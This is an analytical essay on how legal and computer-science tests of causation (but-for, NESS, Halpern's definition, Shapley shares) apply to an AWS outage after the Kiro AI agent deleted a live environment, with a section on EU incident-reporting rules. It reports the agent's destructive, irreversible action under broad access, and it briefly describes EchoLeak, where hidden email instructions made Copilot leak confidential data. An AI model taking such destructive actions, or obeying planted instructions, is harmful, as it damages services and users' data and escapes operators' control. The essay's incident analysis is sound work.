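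The same paragraph relaxes the test for uncertain cases. Its English is clumsy, but it seems to require only that the harm would probably not have occurred otherwise. This threshold matters for safeguards that work only some of the time. If a reviewer catches nine in ten dangerous changes, a missing review passes the test, because a review would probably have prevented the harm. If the reviewer catches only four in ten, the missing review fails the test, even though a review would have cut the chance of an outage from 100 percent to 60 percent.

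Paragraph 13 also covers indirect causes. In one example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. In another, recruitment software discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. In each of the four examples, a person or organisation acts on the AI's output before any harm occurs, and the AI system still counts as an indirect cause. Before one of Amazon's retail outages in March 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. By the same reasoning, the tool was an indirect cause of that outage, although Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI".

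#### Would a misconfigured role be an excluded error?

Paragraph 14 narrows this by limiting causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Amazon's account of the December outage, which cites "user error" and a "misconfigured role", seems at first to fit this exclusion.

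But the error has to be unexpected, and giving a tool too much access is among the most common mistakes in computing. Amazon relied on this when it argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool. Showing that a mistake is common supports the argument that another actor would have made it, but weakens the argument that the provider of an AI agent could not have expected it. The senior AWS employee who spoke to the Financial Times called the outage "entirely foreseeable". Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", but this described one engineer's role, whereas paragraph 14 seems to concern what a provider should expect of its users in general.

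It is also unclear who made the error. Whoever set up the role may never have used Kiro, and the engineer who did use it may have done nothing unusual. The draft does not define "system-users".

The words "not due to" are also a problem because the outage had several causes. If an incident can be excluded whenever an unexpected user error contributed to it, a provider could leave out one in which its system also malfunctioned badly. If the user's error has to be the only cause, the exclusion adds nothing, since an incident without an AI malfunction among its causes already fails the test in paragraph 13. The Commission presumably means something in between, but the draft gives no way to weigh the two causes.

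A misconfigured role probably would not fall under the exclusion unless the misconfiguration was very strange. Even if it did, the exclusion would determine only whether a provider had to report the incident, and the agent's choice would still be a factual cause.

The "user error" defence is weaker elsewhere in EU law. The European Commission notes in a footnote that the medical device rules count user errors that result from a device's ergonomic features as incidents. A comparable rule for agents might cover approval prompts so frequent or vague that engineers accept them without reading them.

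None of this would have required Amazon to report the December outage. Kiro is a general coding tool and probably not a high-risk system, and the failure was in China. Under the draft, a disruption of critical infrastructure must also be irreversible to be reportable, for example because essential records are permanently lost, but Cost Explorer came back.

#### When the duty applies

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The draft came out on 26 September 2025, with comments open until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December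 2026, so paragraphs 13 and 14 may still change.

The reporting duty formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect for some time. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. It doesn't amend Article 73, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the regulation doesn't address keep their original dates.

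However, the postponed part of the Act includes Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until that article applies, it is hard to see which systems the reporting duty could cover. Many older systems may remain outside the duty even later, because the Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly after that. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception.

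### Does the test find too many causes?

A common complaint about the but-for test is that it counts almost everything as a cause. The December outage would not have happened if Amazon had never launched Kiro, if the engineer had taken another job, or if nobody had invented cloud computing. Listing all of these would teach an investigator little about the outage.

Defenders of the test can accept that these are factual causes and deny that counting them is a defect. The test identifies what contributed to an outcome, and investigators select among those causes afterwards. They normally begin with factors that someone could have changed and might want to change next time. CSET's requirement of a clear chain of events and the Commission's exclusion of unexpected user errors also shorten the list. People can argue about these limits without reopening the question of what would have happened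 otherwise.

The test does exclude some candidate causes, such as the AI on the Delhi train and the doctor's failure to examine the night watchman. Amazon's target for AI use among its developers was a but-for cause of the December outage only if, without the target, the engineer would not have given Kiro the job. The engineer might well have used Kiro anyway, and Amazon could find out by asking.

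The complaint is right, though, that passing the test doesn't show much, because the test can't rank causes or divide responsibility among them. In the three-condition model, removing any one condition prevents the whole outage, so each accounts for 100 percent of it, and assigning each a third would be arbitrary. The test can refute "not AI", but it doesn't support a headline that names only the AI, since "missing review takes down AWS service" would be just as accurate.

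The complaint that the but-for test is too generous doesn't help Amazon much either. If passing the test doesn't show that the agent's choice was a cause, it also doesn't show that the misconfigured role was one.

### How finely to describe the harm and the alternative

Another objection is that the test's answer can depend on how the harm is described. Suppose that if Kiro had not deleted the environment, it would have restarted the service and caused a five-minute outage. Deleting the environment then counts as a cause of "Cost Explorer went down for 13 hours" but not of "Cost Explorer went down", which would have happened anyway.

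The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" rightly favours the more detailed description, because the test can miss real causes when the harm is described too vaguely. Everyone dies eventually, so a poisoner could argue that the victim would have died anyway. But too much detail makes the test count irrelevant factors as causes. Suppose a slow connection delayed Kiro's command by two seconds. Without the delay, the outage would have begun at a slightly different moment, but nobody would call the connection a cause of the outage.

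The best reply is to describe the harm, before testing any factor, by the features that made it matter, such as its length, the customers affected and any data lost. The investigator can then ask how much each factor changed those features. In the imagined case, the agent's choice accounts for 12 hours and 55 minutes of the 13-hour outage, and the slow connection for none of it.

Describing the alternative is harder. "If Kiro had not chosen to delete the environment" leaves open what it would have done instead.

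| What Kiro does instead | Would the outage have happened? |
|---|---|
| Makes a smaller repair | Probably not, if one was available |
| Builds the new environment before removing the old one | Probably not |
| Asks the engineer before deleting | Depends on the engineer's answer |
| Does nothing | No, unless the original fault caused one |
| Deletes the environment an hour later | Yes |

We can dismiss deleting an hour later because it keeps the choice whose effect we are testing. The others are all real possibilities. The philosopher David Lewis proposed judging a counterfactual by the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Here, that suggests asking what Kiro would most likely have done if it had rejected deletion, which depends on what other repairs were available to it.

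The Commission's draft avoids some of this difficulty by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had performed as its provider intended or stated. But the causal finding then depends on what the provider promised. If Kiro's documentation allowed it to rebuild environments, deletion might not be a malfunction, although the draft also lists "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions. Hoffmann and Frase avoid this dependence because they accept that a system working exactly as intended can still cause harm.

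The access setting and the missing review raise the same difficulty. "Narrower access" could mean permission only to read data, or permission to change everything except the production environment. "A review" could mean one by a careful colleague or by a tired one. An investigator should therefore state the full comparison for each factor. For example, they could say that Cost Explorer went down because Kiro rebuilt the environment rather than correcting one setting within it. Others can then check whether that repair was available and would have worked.

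## Tests for harms with more than one sufficient cause

The but-for test can miss a real cause when something else would have produced the same harm. Legal scholars and computer scientists have developed other tests for such cases. Two invented variants of the outage illustrate the problem.

### Where the but-for test fails

In the two-agent case, two agents working on the same fault each decide to delete and recreate the environment, and their delete commands arrive at the same time. Either command alone would have caused the outage. This is overdetermination, in which two or more factors are present and each would have been enough to produce the harm.

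In the script case, a single agent deletes the environment at 10:00. A faulty clean-up script with the same permissions would have deleted it at 10:05 if it had still existed. This is preemption, in which one factor causes the harm before another would have. In both cases the access is as broad as it was in December, and nobody reviews the changes.

If either agent had chosen another repair, the other agent's command would still have caused the outage, so neither agent's choice was a but-for cause. The broad access and the missing review were both but-for causes, because correcting either would have stopped both commands. By this test, only the configuration caused the outage, although two agents separately chose to delete a live environment. The script case has the same result, because the script would have caused an outage if the agent had not. An operator could remove an agent's choice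 from the list of causes just by running a second agent that makes the same mistake.

*Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) illustrates the problem with two fires, either of which would have destroyed a house on its own. The fires may merge before they reach the house, or one may burn it down before the other arrives. Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause in either case. Wright and Puppe, who are legal scholars, consider this contrary to common sense and to most court decisions, and they add that such cases are not rare.

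Describing the harm in more detail, for example as an outage that began at 10:00 rather than 10:05, can rescue the test. But too much detail turns irrelevant factors into causes, as in the earlier example of the slow connection. Wright and Puppe also object that people who add such details have already decided what the cause was and are choosing a description to fit. The starting time also doesn't help when two commands arrive together. A preempting cause can even delay the harm, as in a well-known puzzle about a traveller in the desert. One enemy poisons the traveller's canteen, and another, who doesn't know about the poison, empties it. The traveller dies of thirst, possibly later than the poison would have killed.

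Another way is to test the competing factors as a group. If neither agent had issued its command, there would have been no outage, so the two commands pass as a pair. But the agent and the script also pass as a pair, although the script deleted nothing. Without further restrictions, any group that contains a real cause and an irrelevant fact also passes.

A few people accept that when each of two factors was enough to cause a harm, neither is individually a cause. According to Wright and Puppe, the legal scholar Friedrich Toepel holds this view. Wright and Puppe also criticise the US Supreme Court for insisting on the but-for test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), though the court hinted at possible exceptions.

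### The NESS test

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker sense of "necessary". A condition can belong to a set of conditions that are jointly sufficient for an outcome, and in their words "it is necessary because it is required to complete this set", even though the outcome might have happened without it. Hart and Honoré used this idea to identify "causally relevant factors", then looked for further criteria to single out one or a few as causes. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, kept the idea, dropped the further criteria, and named the result the NESS test. Puppe had published much the same test in German in 1980 without knowing of Hart and Honoré's work.

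Under the NESS test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. An investigator can apply it in three steps:

1. Find a set of conditions that really held and that together were enough for the harm.
2. Take the suspected cause out of the set.
3. Check whether the remaining conditions are still enough. If they are not, the factor was a cause.

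The last step excludes irrelevant facts, such as what the engineer ate for lunch, because a sufficient set that includes them is still sufficient without them.

In the original three-condition model, the broad access (*B*), the agent's choice to delete (*D*) and the lack of review (*N*) form a sufficient set. Removing any one of them makes the set insufficient, so all three are causes, as they are under the but-for test. The two tests always agree when only one sufficient set exists.

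In the two-agent case there are two such sets. Both contain the access and the missing review, but one also contains agent 1's command and the other agent 2's. Each command is necessary to its own set, so both are causes. Critics object that an investigator who leaves agent 2 out of a set is pretending that agent 2 did nothing. Wright and Puppe reply that leaving agent 2 out assumes nothing about what it did, and that the investigator still has to check that nothing outside the set interfered.

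The test also covers factors that were not necessary for the harm and could not have produced it without another factor of the same kind. Suppose that a production change needs approval from two of three reviewing agents, and all three approve a disastrous one. No single approval was necessary, and none would have been enough alone. Any two approvals complete a sufficient set, so each is a NESS cause. Wright and Puppe make the same point about three votes for a proposal that needed two.

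The script case depends on a requirement Wright stressed in later work. A set counts only if it is "completely instantiated", meaning that every condition the relevant causal law requires was actually present. The agent's command required an environment that existed at 10:00, and the script's command required one that existed at 10:05. Only the first condition was met, so the agent's choice was a cause and the script was not.

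The same reasoning would apply if Amazon could prove that the engineer in December would have typed the deletion had the agent not chosen it. The agent's choice would not be a but-for cause, because the outage would have happened anyway. But the NESS test considers only conditions that actually occurred. Nobody typed the engineer's command, so it doesn't count, and the agent's choice still completes a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outage. Under this test, proof that a person would have done the same doesn't show that the AI was not a cause.

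Wright also changed the wording in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, expanding NESS as "necessary for the sufficiency of a sufficient set". This makes it clearer that the factor must be necessary for the set rather than for the harm. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the analysis and that courts increasingly do once they learn of it, though Wright, as the test's author, may not be a neutral judge of its reception.

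### A supervisor who did not halt the agent

Suppose now that a supervisor was watching the agent's session, with the job of halting it if it tried anything destructive, and did nothing. Let *H* stand for "the supervisor halts the agent in time". With ¬ read as "not", the model becomes

*O* = *B* ∧ *D* ∧ *N* ∧ ¬*H*

The outage would not have happened if the supervisor had acted, so the omission was a but-for cause. It was also a NESS cause, because the other three conditions now guarantee an outage only if nobody halts the agent.

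Some philosophers deny that an absence can cause anything. Wright and Puppe reply that every causal process involving human actions includes absences. The original model already includes an absence, since *N* is the absence of a reviewer. Wright holds that an omission usually contributes to a harm through the failure of some process that would have prevented it.

A harder problem is that many other people also failed to halt the agent. Any colleague with the right permissions could have stopped it, so each colleague's inaction passes both tests. Only the supervisor had the job of watching, but that is a fact about duties, not about how the outage happened. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for auditing incidents that involve several robots or AI agents. Its models include a variable for a missing action, such as a halt that nobody sent, only if someone had a duty to take that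 action. This seems a sensible way to keep the list of candidate causes short. Duties determine which omissions are tested, but the test itself still concerns only what would have made a difference.

Two omissions can also overlap. Suppose the halt button that the supervisor did not press was also broken. Neither the supervisor's inaction nor the fault was a but-for cause, because correcting only one would not have saved the service. But each was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, so both were causes on a simple application of the NESS test.

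The legal scholar David Fischer illustrated this problem with the case of a mechanic who fails to repair a car's brakes and a driver who never presses them. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, regard it as one of the few telling criticisms of Wright. One could argue equally well that the supervisor's inaction preempted the fault, because the button never had a signal to lose, or that the fault came first, because no halt was possible once the button had broken. It is hard to think of another fact about the incident that would settle this.

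### Halpern's definition

Computer scientists make these judgements more exact by writing the situation as a structural causal model, which consists of a list of variables and a set of equations. Factors outside the model, such as whatever led the agent to choose deletion, fix the values of some variables, and the equations determine the rest. Each equation works like an assignment in a program, where the left side takes its value from the right side and not the other way round. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, the modeller replaces its equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

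The equation for the December outage is already a very small model of this kind. The script case needs a few more variables. Let *A* stand for "the agent issues a delete command at 10:00" and *S* for "the script issues one at 10:05". Let *X* stand for "the agent's command deletes the environment" and *Y* for "the script's command deletes the environment". With ∨ read as "or", the equations are

*X* = *B* ∧ *N* ∧ *A*

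*Y* = *B* ∧ *N* ∧ *S* ∧ ¬*X*

*O* = *X* ∨ *Y*

The equation for *Y* includes ¬*X* because the script can't delete an environment that is already gone. In the case described, *A*, *S* and *X* are true and *Y* is false.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Judea Pearl used such models in 2001 to define what it means for one particular event to cause another. They revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Under the 2015 version, a candidate is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

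1. The candidate and the harm both actually occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if these keep their actual values and the candidate changes, the harm does not occur.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is that [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*]¬φ is true in the model. Here *X* is any candidate cause, not just the variable in the script case. The value *x′* is one that *X* did not actually have, *W* is the set of variables held fixed at their actual values *w*, and φ is the harm.

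If *W* is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under Halpern's definition. The broad access, the agent's choice and the missing review therefore all remain causes of the December outage. The definition differs from the but-for test only when the modeller has to hold something fixed or change several things at once.

| Case | What changes | What stays at its actual value | Outage? |
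|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The agent chooses another repair | Nothing needed | No |
| Two agents | Agent 1 chooses another repair | Any other variables | Yes |
| Two agents | Both agents choose another repair | Nothing needed | No |
| Script | The agent chooses another repair | "The script deletes nothing" | No |
| Script | The script does not run | Any other variables | Yes |
| Omission | The supervisor halts the agent | Nothing needed | No |

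In the two-agent case, neither command is a cause alone, but the two together are. Halpern calls each command "part of a cause" and notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes. Being part of a cause should therefore be enough to include agent 1 in an incident record. The distinction between a cause and part of a cause is still useful because it separates harms that needed every factor from harms that would have happened even with one factor removed.

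In the script case, the agent's choice is a cause by itself. If we hold fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing and remove the agent's command, the service stays up. The script is not a cause, because the outage occurs without it whatever else we hold fixed. We can treat the engineer who would have typed the deletion in the same way. If we hold fixed the fact that the engineer typed nothing and change the agent's choice, the outage does not occur.

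The two earlier versions of the definition also allowed the modeller, under some further restrictions, to give other variables values they never had, which sometimes led to false positives. Suppose one person loads a gun that nobody fires, while somebody else shoots a prisoner dead with a different gun. The 2001 version counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, because loading it would have mattered if someone had fired it and the real killer had not shot. The 2015 version excludes it because neither of those things happened.

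Holding facts fixed can also produce situations that nobody thinks would have happened. In the script case, we have to imagine that the script runs, finds the environment intact and fails to delete it. Halpern defends the approach by arguing that people reason in much the same way when they explain such cases. An engineer asked why the agent and not the script took the service down would point out that the script never deleted anything.

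Du and Chen first discard any command whose effect never reached the harm, then apply Halpern's definition. They prove that this procedure agrees with the NESS test in models where an additional condition can never prevent the harm. The NESS test, which comes from law, and Halpern's definition, which comes from computer science, are therefore much closer than they sound.

### Degree of responsibility

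All these tests give yes-or-no answers, but we may want to distinguish an agent whose choice decided everything from one of many agents that made the same mistake. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for this purpose. For any cause, it is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the harm depended on that cause alone. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0. Despite the name, the measure takes no account of intentions and doesn't imply that anyone acted wrongly. It comes from the 2001 definition, which allows other variables to change.

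In the original outage, the harm depends on each of the three conditions. No other variable has to change, so *k* = 0 and each condition has degree 1 / (0 + 1) = 1. In the two-agent case, the outage depends on agent 1's command only if agent 2's command is absent. One variable has to change, so *k* = 1 and agent 1 has degree 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2. Agent 2 also has degree 1/2, by the same reasoning.

The two halves do not mean that each agent did half the damage. The degrees are not shares of a total, as Du and Chen also warn, and their sum varies widely from case to case.

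| Case | Factors counted | Degree of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original outage | Access, agent's choice, missing review | 1 | 3 |
| Two agents | The two delete commands | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three approvals where two are enough | The three approvals | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Election won 11–0 | The 11 votes for the winner | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Election won 6–5 | The six votes for the winner | 1 | 6 |

In Chockler and Halpern's example of an 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any remaining supporter's vote would be decisive. In their 6–5 election, every winning vote was already decisive.

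The two halves in the two-agent case add up to 1 only because the table leaves out the access and the missing review. Each of these has degree 1, so the full sum is 3. The degree measures how close the harm came to depending on a single factor, so it helps judge how much redundancy there was. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure a system's fault tolerance.

Degree of responsibility would be a bad way to divide a repair bill. If a third agent had issued the same delete command, the degrees for agents 1 and 2 would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, even though both behaved the same way and the damage was no smaller. If developers paid compensation in proportion to their agents' degrees, each would pay less whenever other agents made the same mistake.

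### Does "sufficient" already mean "causes"?

Fumerton and Kress object that the NESS test handles preemption only by giving "sufficient" a special meaning. In the ordinary sense, conditions are sufficient if the harm must follow from them under the laws of nature. Just before 10:00 in the script case, the environment exists, a script with broad access is certain to run at 10:05, and nobody will review the change. These facts alone guarantee that the service will be down by 10:06, because either the script will delete the environment or something else will have done so first. Without the script, the remaining facts do not guarantee the outage. The script is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, so the test wrongly counts it as a cause.

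Wright's answer is to require complete instantiation. Wright and Puppe give the example of someone who drinks a poison that has no antidote and, while it is still working, is beheaded by an attacker with an axe. The poison was certain to kill within hours, but only the bodily process by which the axe kills was completed. Similarly, the script's deletion process never got past looking for an environment.

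Fumerton and Kress think this gives up the original idea. The conditions now have to be *causally* sufficient, and a definition of causation that depends on understanding causal sufficiency risks being circular.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) makes a related complaint that verbal definitions leave open what counts as a sufficient condition or as part of one. Halpern therefore defines everything relative to a causal model. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already translated a version of the NESS test into such models. The translated test agreed with the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time under conditions that held in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

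A causal model already contains causal information, but Halpern argues that using one to define a cause isn't circular. In his view, the equations describe what happens when someone intervenes on a variable, and don't state which event caused which on a particular occasion. People usually agree on the equations even when they disagree about the cause.

I find this reply convincing for incident investigation. An engineer can run a delete command on a test system and learn that it does nothing if its target doesn't exist, without knowing what caused any particular outage. The definition then combines this general knowledge with the facts of the incident. The reply is less helpful to a philosopher who wants to explain causation in non-causal terms, because intervening on a variable is already a causal idea.

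Fumerton and Kress also object that the NESS test assumes a deterministic world, in which the same conditions always have the same result. This is a problem for AI agents because language models usually choose their output partly at random. The same request could lead to a deletion in one run and a smaller repair in the next, so the request and the agent's settings may not be sufficient for the choice to delete. Wright and Puppe maintain that their account still applies when the world is only partly random. The objection matters less for the outage itself, because the command's effect on the environment is highly predictable once the agent has issued it.

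### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The results also depend on what the modeller includes. If we leave *X* and *Y* out of the script case, the model contains only the two commands and the outage:

*O* = *B* ∧ *N* ∧ (*A* ∨ *S*)

This has the same form as the two-agent case. Under Halpern's definition, the agent and the script are now each part of a cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Adding *X* and *Y* makes the agent's choice a cause by itself, with degree 1, and the script is no longer part of a cause. But the agent's degree goes back to 1/2 if the modeller refuses to consider situations that contradict the story, such as a reliable script that finds the environment and fails to delete it. Chockler and Halpern point out this complication in an example with the same structure.

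The short model of the script case is easy to reject because it leaves out something that everyone knows, namely that the script deleted nothing. A more troubling example comes from Halpern's discussion of a forest fire that both lightning and a dropped match would have started. Applied to the two-agent case, it works as follows. Let *D₁* and *D₂* stand for the two agents' delete commands. The obvious model is

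*O* = *B* ∧ *N* ∧ (*D₁* ∨ *D₂*)

Now add one variable, *R*, for "only agent 2 issues a delete command":

*R* = ¬*D₁* ∧ *D₂*

*O* = *B* ∧ *N* ∧ (*D₁* ∨ *R*)

The two models predict the same outcome for every combination of commands but imply different causes. Both agents issued commands, so *R* is actually false. If we hold it false and remove agent 1's command, there is no outage, so agent 1's command is a cause by itself. Whatever we hold fixed, removing agent 2's command does not prevent the outage, so agent 2's command is not even part of a cause. The developer of agent 2 would prefer this model, and the developer of agent 1 could build the same model with the agents' roles swapped.

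Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage. A modeller who adds only *R* is asking whether the outage came about through agent 1, and can use the definition to answer that question. A modeller who adds separate variables for "only agent 1", "only agent 2" and "both" finds that each command is a cause by itself. Halpern also argues that people who accept the definition can stop arguing about what "cause" means and focus on the right question, which is which model better represents what happened. People in court often argue about this anyway.

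This defence works as long as the evidence can show which model is correct. In the script case, a log could show that the script found no environment. In the two-agent case, the equation with *R* treats agent 2's command as a backup that has an effect only when agent 1 sends none. If the commands arrived together and the system treated them alike, an investigator can reject that equation as false. But if no log shows when the commands arrived, the verdict may depend on the choice of model, and each party will know which model favours it.

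Modellers also choose which values a variable can take, and this choice can affect what counts as a cause. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes. If 50 was enough, each company is part of a cause under the 2015 definition. If it took 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under that definition. Under the two earlier versions, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 100 or nothing. The answer would depend on the allowed values in the same way if two agents filled a disk that had 80 gigabytes free, one writing 100 gigabytes and the other 60.

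Supporters of the NESS test disagree about such cases too. Wright would count the smaller polluter as a cause, because the larger company did dump "at least 20 kilograms", and that amount plus the smaller company's 60 is just sufficient for the harm. Puppe rejects this and insists on using each company's actual contribution. Wright argues that it makes no physical difference who supplied which part of the total. That seems right for a river, where the fish absorb a mixture of both companies' waste.

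When investigators can't tell which model is correct, Chockler and Halpern's approach allows them to assign probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose the surviving records make it equally likely that the two agents' commands arrived together and that agent 1's command arrived first and did all the damage. Agent 1's degree of responsibility is 1/2 on the first possibility and 1 on the other, so its expected degree is

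(0.5 × 1/2) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.75

Agent 2's expected degree is (0.5 × 1/2) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.25. These figures are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them, and two investigators with the same incomplete log may reasonably choose different probabilities.

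## Permissions and choices as joint causes

The but-for test, the NESS test and Halpern's definition all count both the broad access and the agent's choice to delete as causes of the December outage. On the joint-causation view, an incident record should include both, because neither would have produced the outage alone. A role that permits deletion can exist for years without taking a service down, and an agent that tries to delete something without permission gets an error message.

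If two factors are joint causes, removing either one prevents the harm. This is a stronger claim than saying that both factors were causes. For example, when two agents delete the same environment at the same moment, both commands are causes, but stopping only one of them does not save the environment.

### Why a record needs both

A harm can require both a permission that makes it possible and a choice that brings it about. Often the only difference between the two is which came last, so the choice is not automatically the real cause and the permission mere background. Suppose a company's agents rebuild faulty environments every week and do no damage, because they can reach only test systems. One Monday an administrator widens a role by mistake, and that night's routine rebuild takes down a live service. Most people would say the new permission caused the outage, since the agent did what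 it had always done.

Recording both factors is also useful because different people control them. Whoever manages access at AWS can narrow a role's permissions, while Kiro's developers can change how the agent selects repairs. If a record names only one factor, the people who control the other have no information to act on. Researchers also need both factors recorded for every incident to check whether agents do more damage when their access is broad.

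A claim of joint causation is specific enough to be false, which is a reply to the objection that "it was both" lets a company say many things contributed and then fix none of them. The claim would be false if the engineer told Kiro to delete the environment, because the agent then made no choice in the relevant sense. It would also be false if the original fault was about to take Cost Explorer down anyway, because narrower access would not have prevented the outage. An investigator who records joint causes therefore has to support a separate counterfactual for each.

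The three-condition model also treats access and choice as independent, which they may not be. Having a delete command among its tools may lead an agent to consider deletion when it would otherwise look for another repair. Narrow access would then prevent outages in two ways, by blocking some attempts and by making others less likely. Logs could help separate the two effects, because a blocked attempt leaves a record of the refused command.

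### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to look for several causes at once. They borrow from the study of human error, in which investigators trace a chain from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. Their version for agents has three categories:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
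- **Contextual factors** vary with the deployment. They concern how people define the task, which tools the agent has and what information it receives.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or carries out actions. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors give rise to them. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft repaired. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Copilot's scaffolding did not filter out the instructions, which is a system factor. The attacker could place the email in an inbox that Copilot read, which is a contextual factor. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's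 requests, which would be a cognitive error.

Applied to the December outage, the framework yields more candidates than either side has discussed.

| Category | Possible factor | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System: training or system prompt | Kiro tended to rebuild environments rather than make small repairs | None |
| System: scaffolding | Kiro did not ask for approval, or asked in a way that was easy to ignore | Amazon described only the default setting |
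| Contextual: tools | The agent had more access than the job needed | Amazon accepts that the access was too broad |
| Contextual: task | The engineer's request left the method open | None |
| Contextual: information | The agent had no sign that customers relied on the environment | None |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent treated a live environment like a test one | None |
| Cognitive: decision-making | The agent gave too little weight to smaller repairs | Anonymous sources described its decision, but not the alternatives |

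Amazon's remark about the default setting and the evidence in the last row of the table both come from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Amazon's explanation covers one row of the table.

The missing review has no obvious place in the framework. An approval prompt inside Kiro would be part of the scaffolding, but a company rule that a colleague must approve a change isn't a feature of the agent, its task, its tools or its information. Ezell and colleagues cite as a model a classification that aviation investigators use, which has separate levels for supervision and organisational influences. Adding these levels to the framework would give an investigator somewhere to record the missing review.

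Ezell and colleagues give excessive access less attention than the AWS case suggests it deserves. They list it among the problems with tools, but the danger they describe is that an attacker will exploit it, and nobody attacked AWS in December. The checklist of tool problems in their appendix omits it, so an investigator who used only the checklist could miss the factor that Amazon blames.

A cognitive error is also narrower than a choice. It involves failing to perform the intended task, so an investigator has to know what people intended. If the team's instructions recommended rebuilding faulty environments, the deletion may not have been an error, but the agent's choice would still have been a factual cause.

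Ezell and colleagues present the categories as a source of hypotheses. Finding an entry for every row doesn't show that any of them made a difference. An investigator still needs the but-for or NESS test to show that.

### Why the shares don't add up to 100 percent

Once an investigator has established two causes, people naturally ask how much each contributed. For joint causes, this question has no unique answer. Here are invented outage rates per 10,000 comparable tasks:

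| | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does the tasks | 50 | 1 |
| A person does the tasks | 5 | 1 |

Narrowing the AI's access prevents 49 of its 50 outages, or 98 percent. Replacing the AI with a person while leaving the access broad prevents 45, or 90 percent, which is the excess fraction from the substitution test. The two percentages add up to 188 because many outages count toward both. If neither repair causes new outages, at least 44 of the 50 are outages that either repair alone would have prevented.

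To see where the overlap comes from, start with the person and narrow access, which gives 1 outage. Broadening the access alone adds 4. Bringing in the AI alone adds none. Doing both adds 49, which leaves 45 that neither change explains by itself:

50 = 1 + 4 + 0 + 45

These 45 are the interaction between the two factors. They occur only when an AI has broad access, so they can't be divided between the AI and its access, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

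An analyst can force an answer by introducing the factors one at a time, but the result depends on the order.

| Order | Added by broad access | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access first, then the AI | 4 | 45 |
| The AI first, then access | 49 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 26.5 | 22.5 |

A company that gave its engineers broad access years ago and then adopted agents would see 45 of the 49 extra outages appear after it adopted the agents. A company that introduced agents under narrow access and later broadened it would see all 49 appear after it broadened access. Both end up with 50 outages, but the first could sincerely report the agents as the cause, and the second the broader access.

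The simplest compromise assigns each factor half of the 49 extra outages, or 24.5, even though broad access does some harm without the AI and the AI does no extra harm under narrow access. The average in the last row accounts for this difference. It is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing up what a group achieves together. It assigns about 54 percent of the extra outages to access and 46 percent to the AI. The shares always add up to the total, factors with identical effects get identical shares, and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. These are good properties for a rule that several companies might adopt in advance to divide a repair bill.

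But the shares given by the Shapley value depend on its assumptions and on the investigator's choices. The method gives equal weight to every order of the changes, even if the company made them in one particular order. The investigator must also choose a starting point, here a person with narrow access, and a list of factors. In the three-condition model of the AWS outage, the access, the agent's choice and the missing review each get a third. If one misconfigured role set both the access and the lack of review, an investigator might reasonably combine them into a single factor called "configuration". That would raise the agent's share from a third to a half, with configuration getting the other half.

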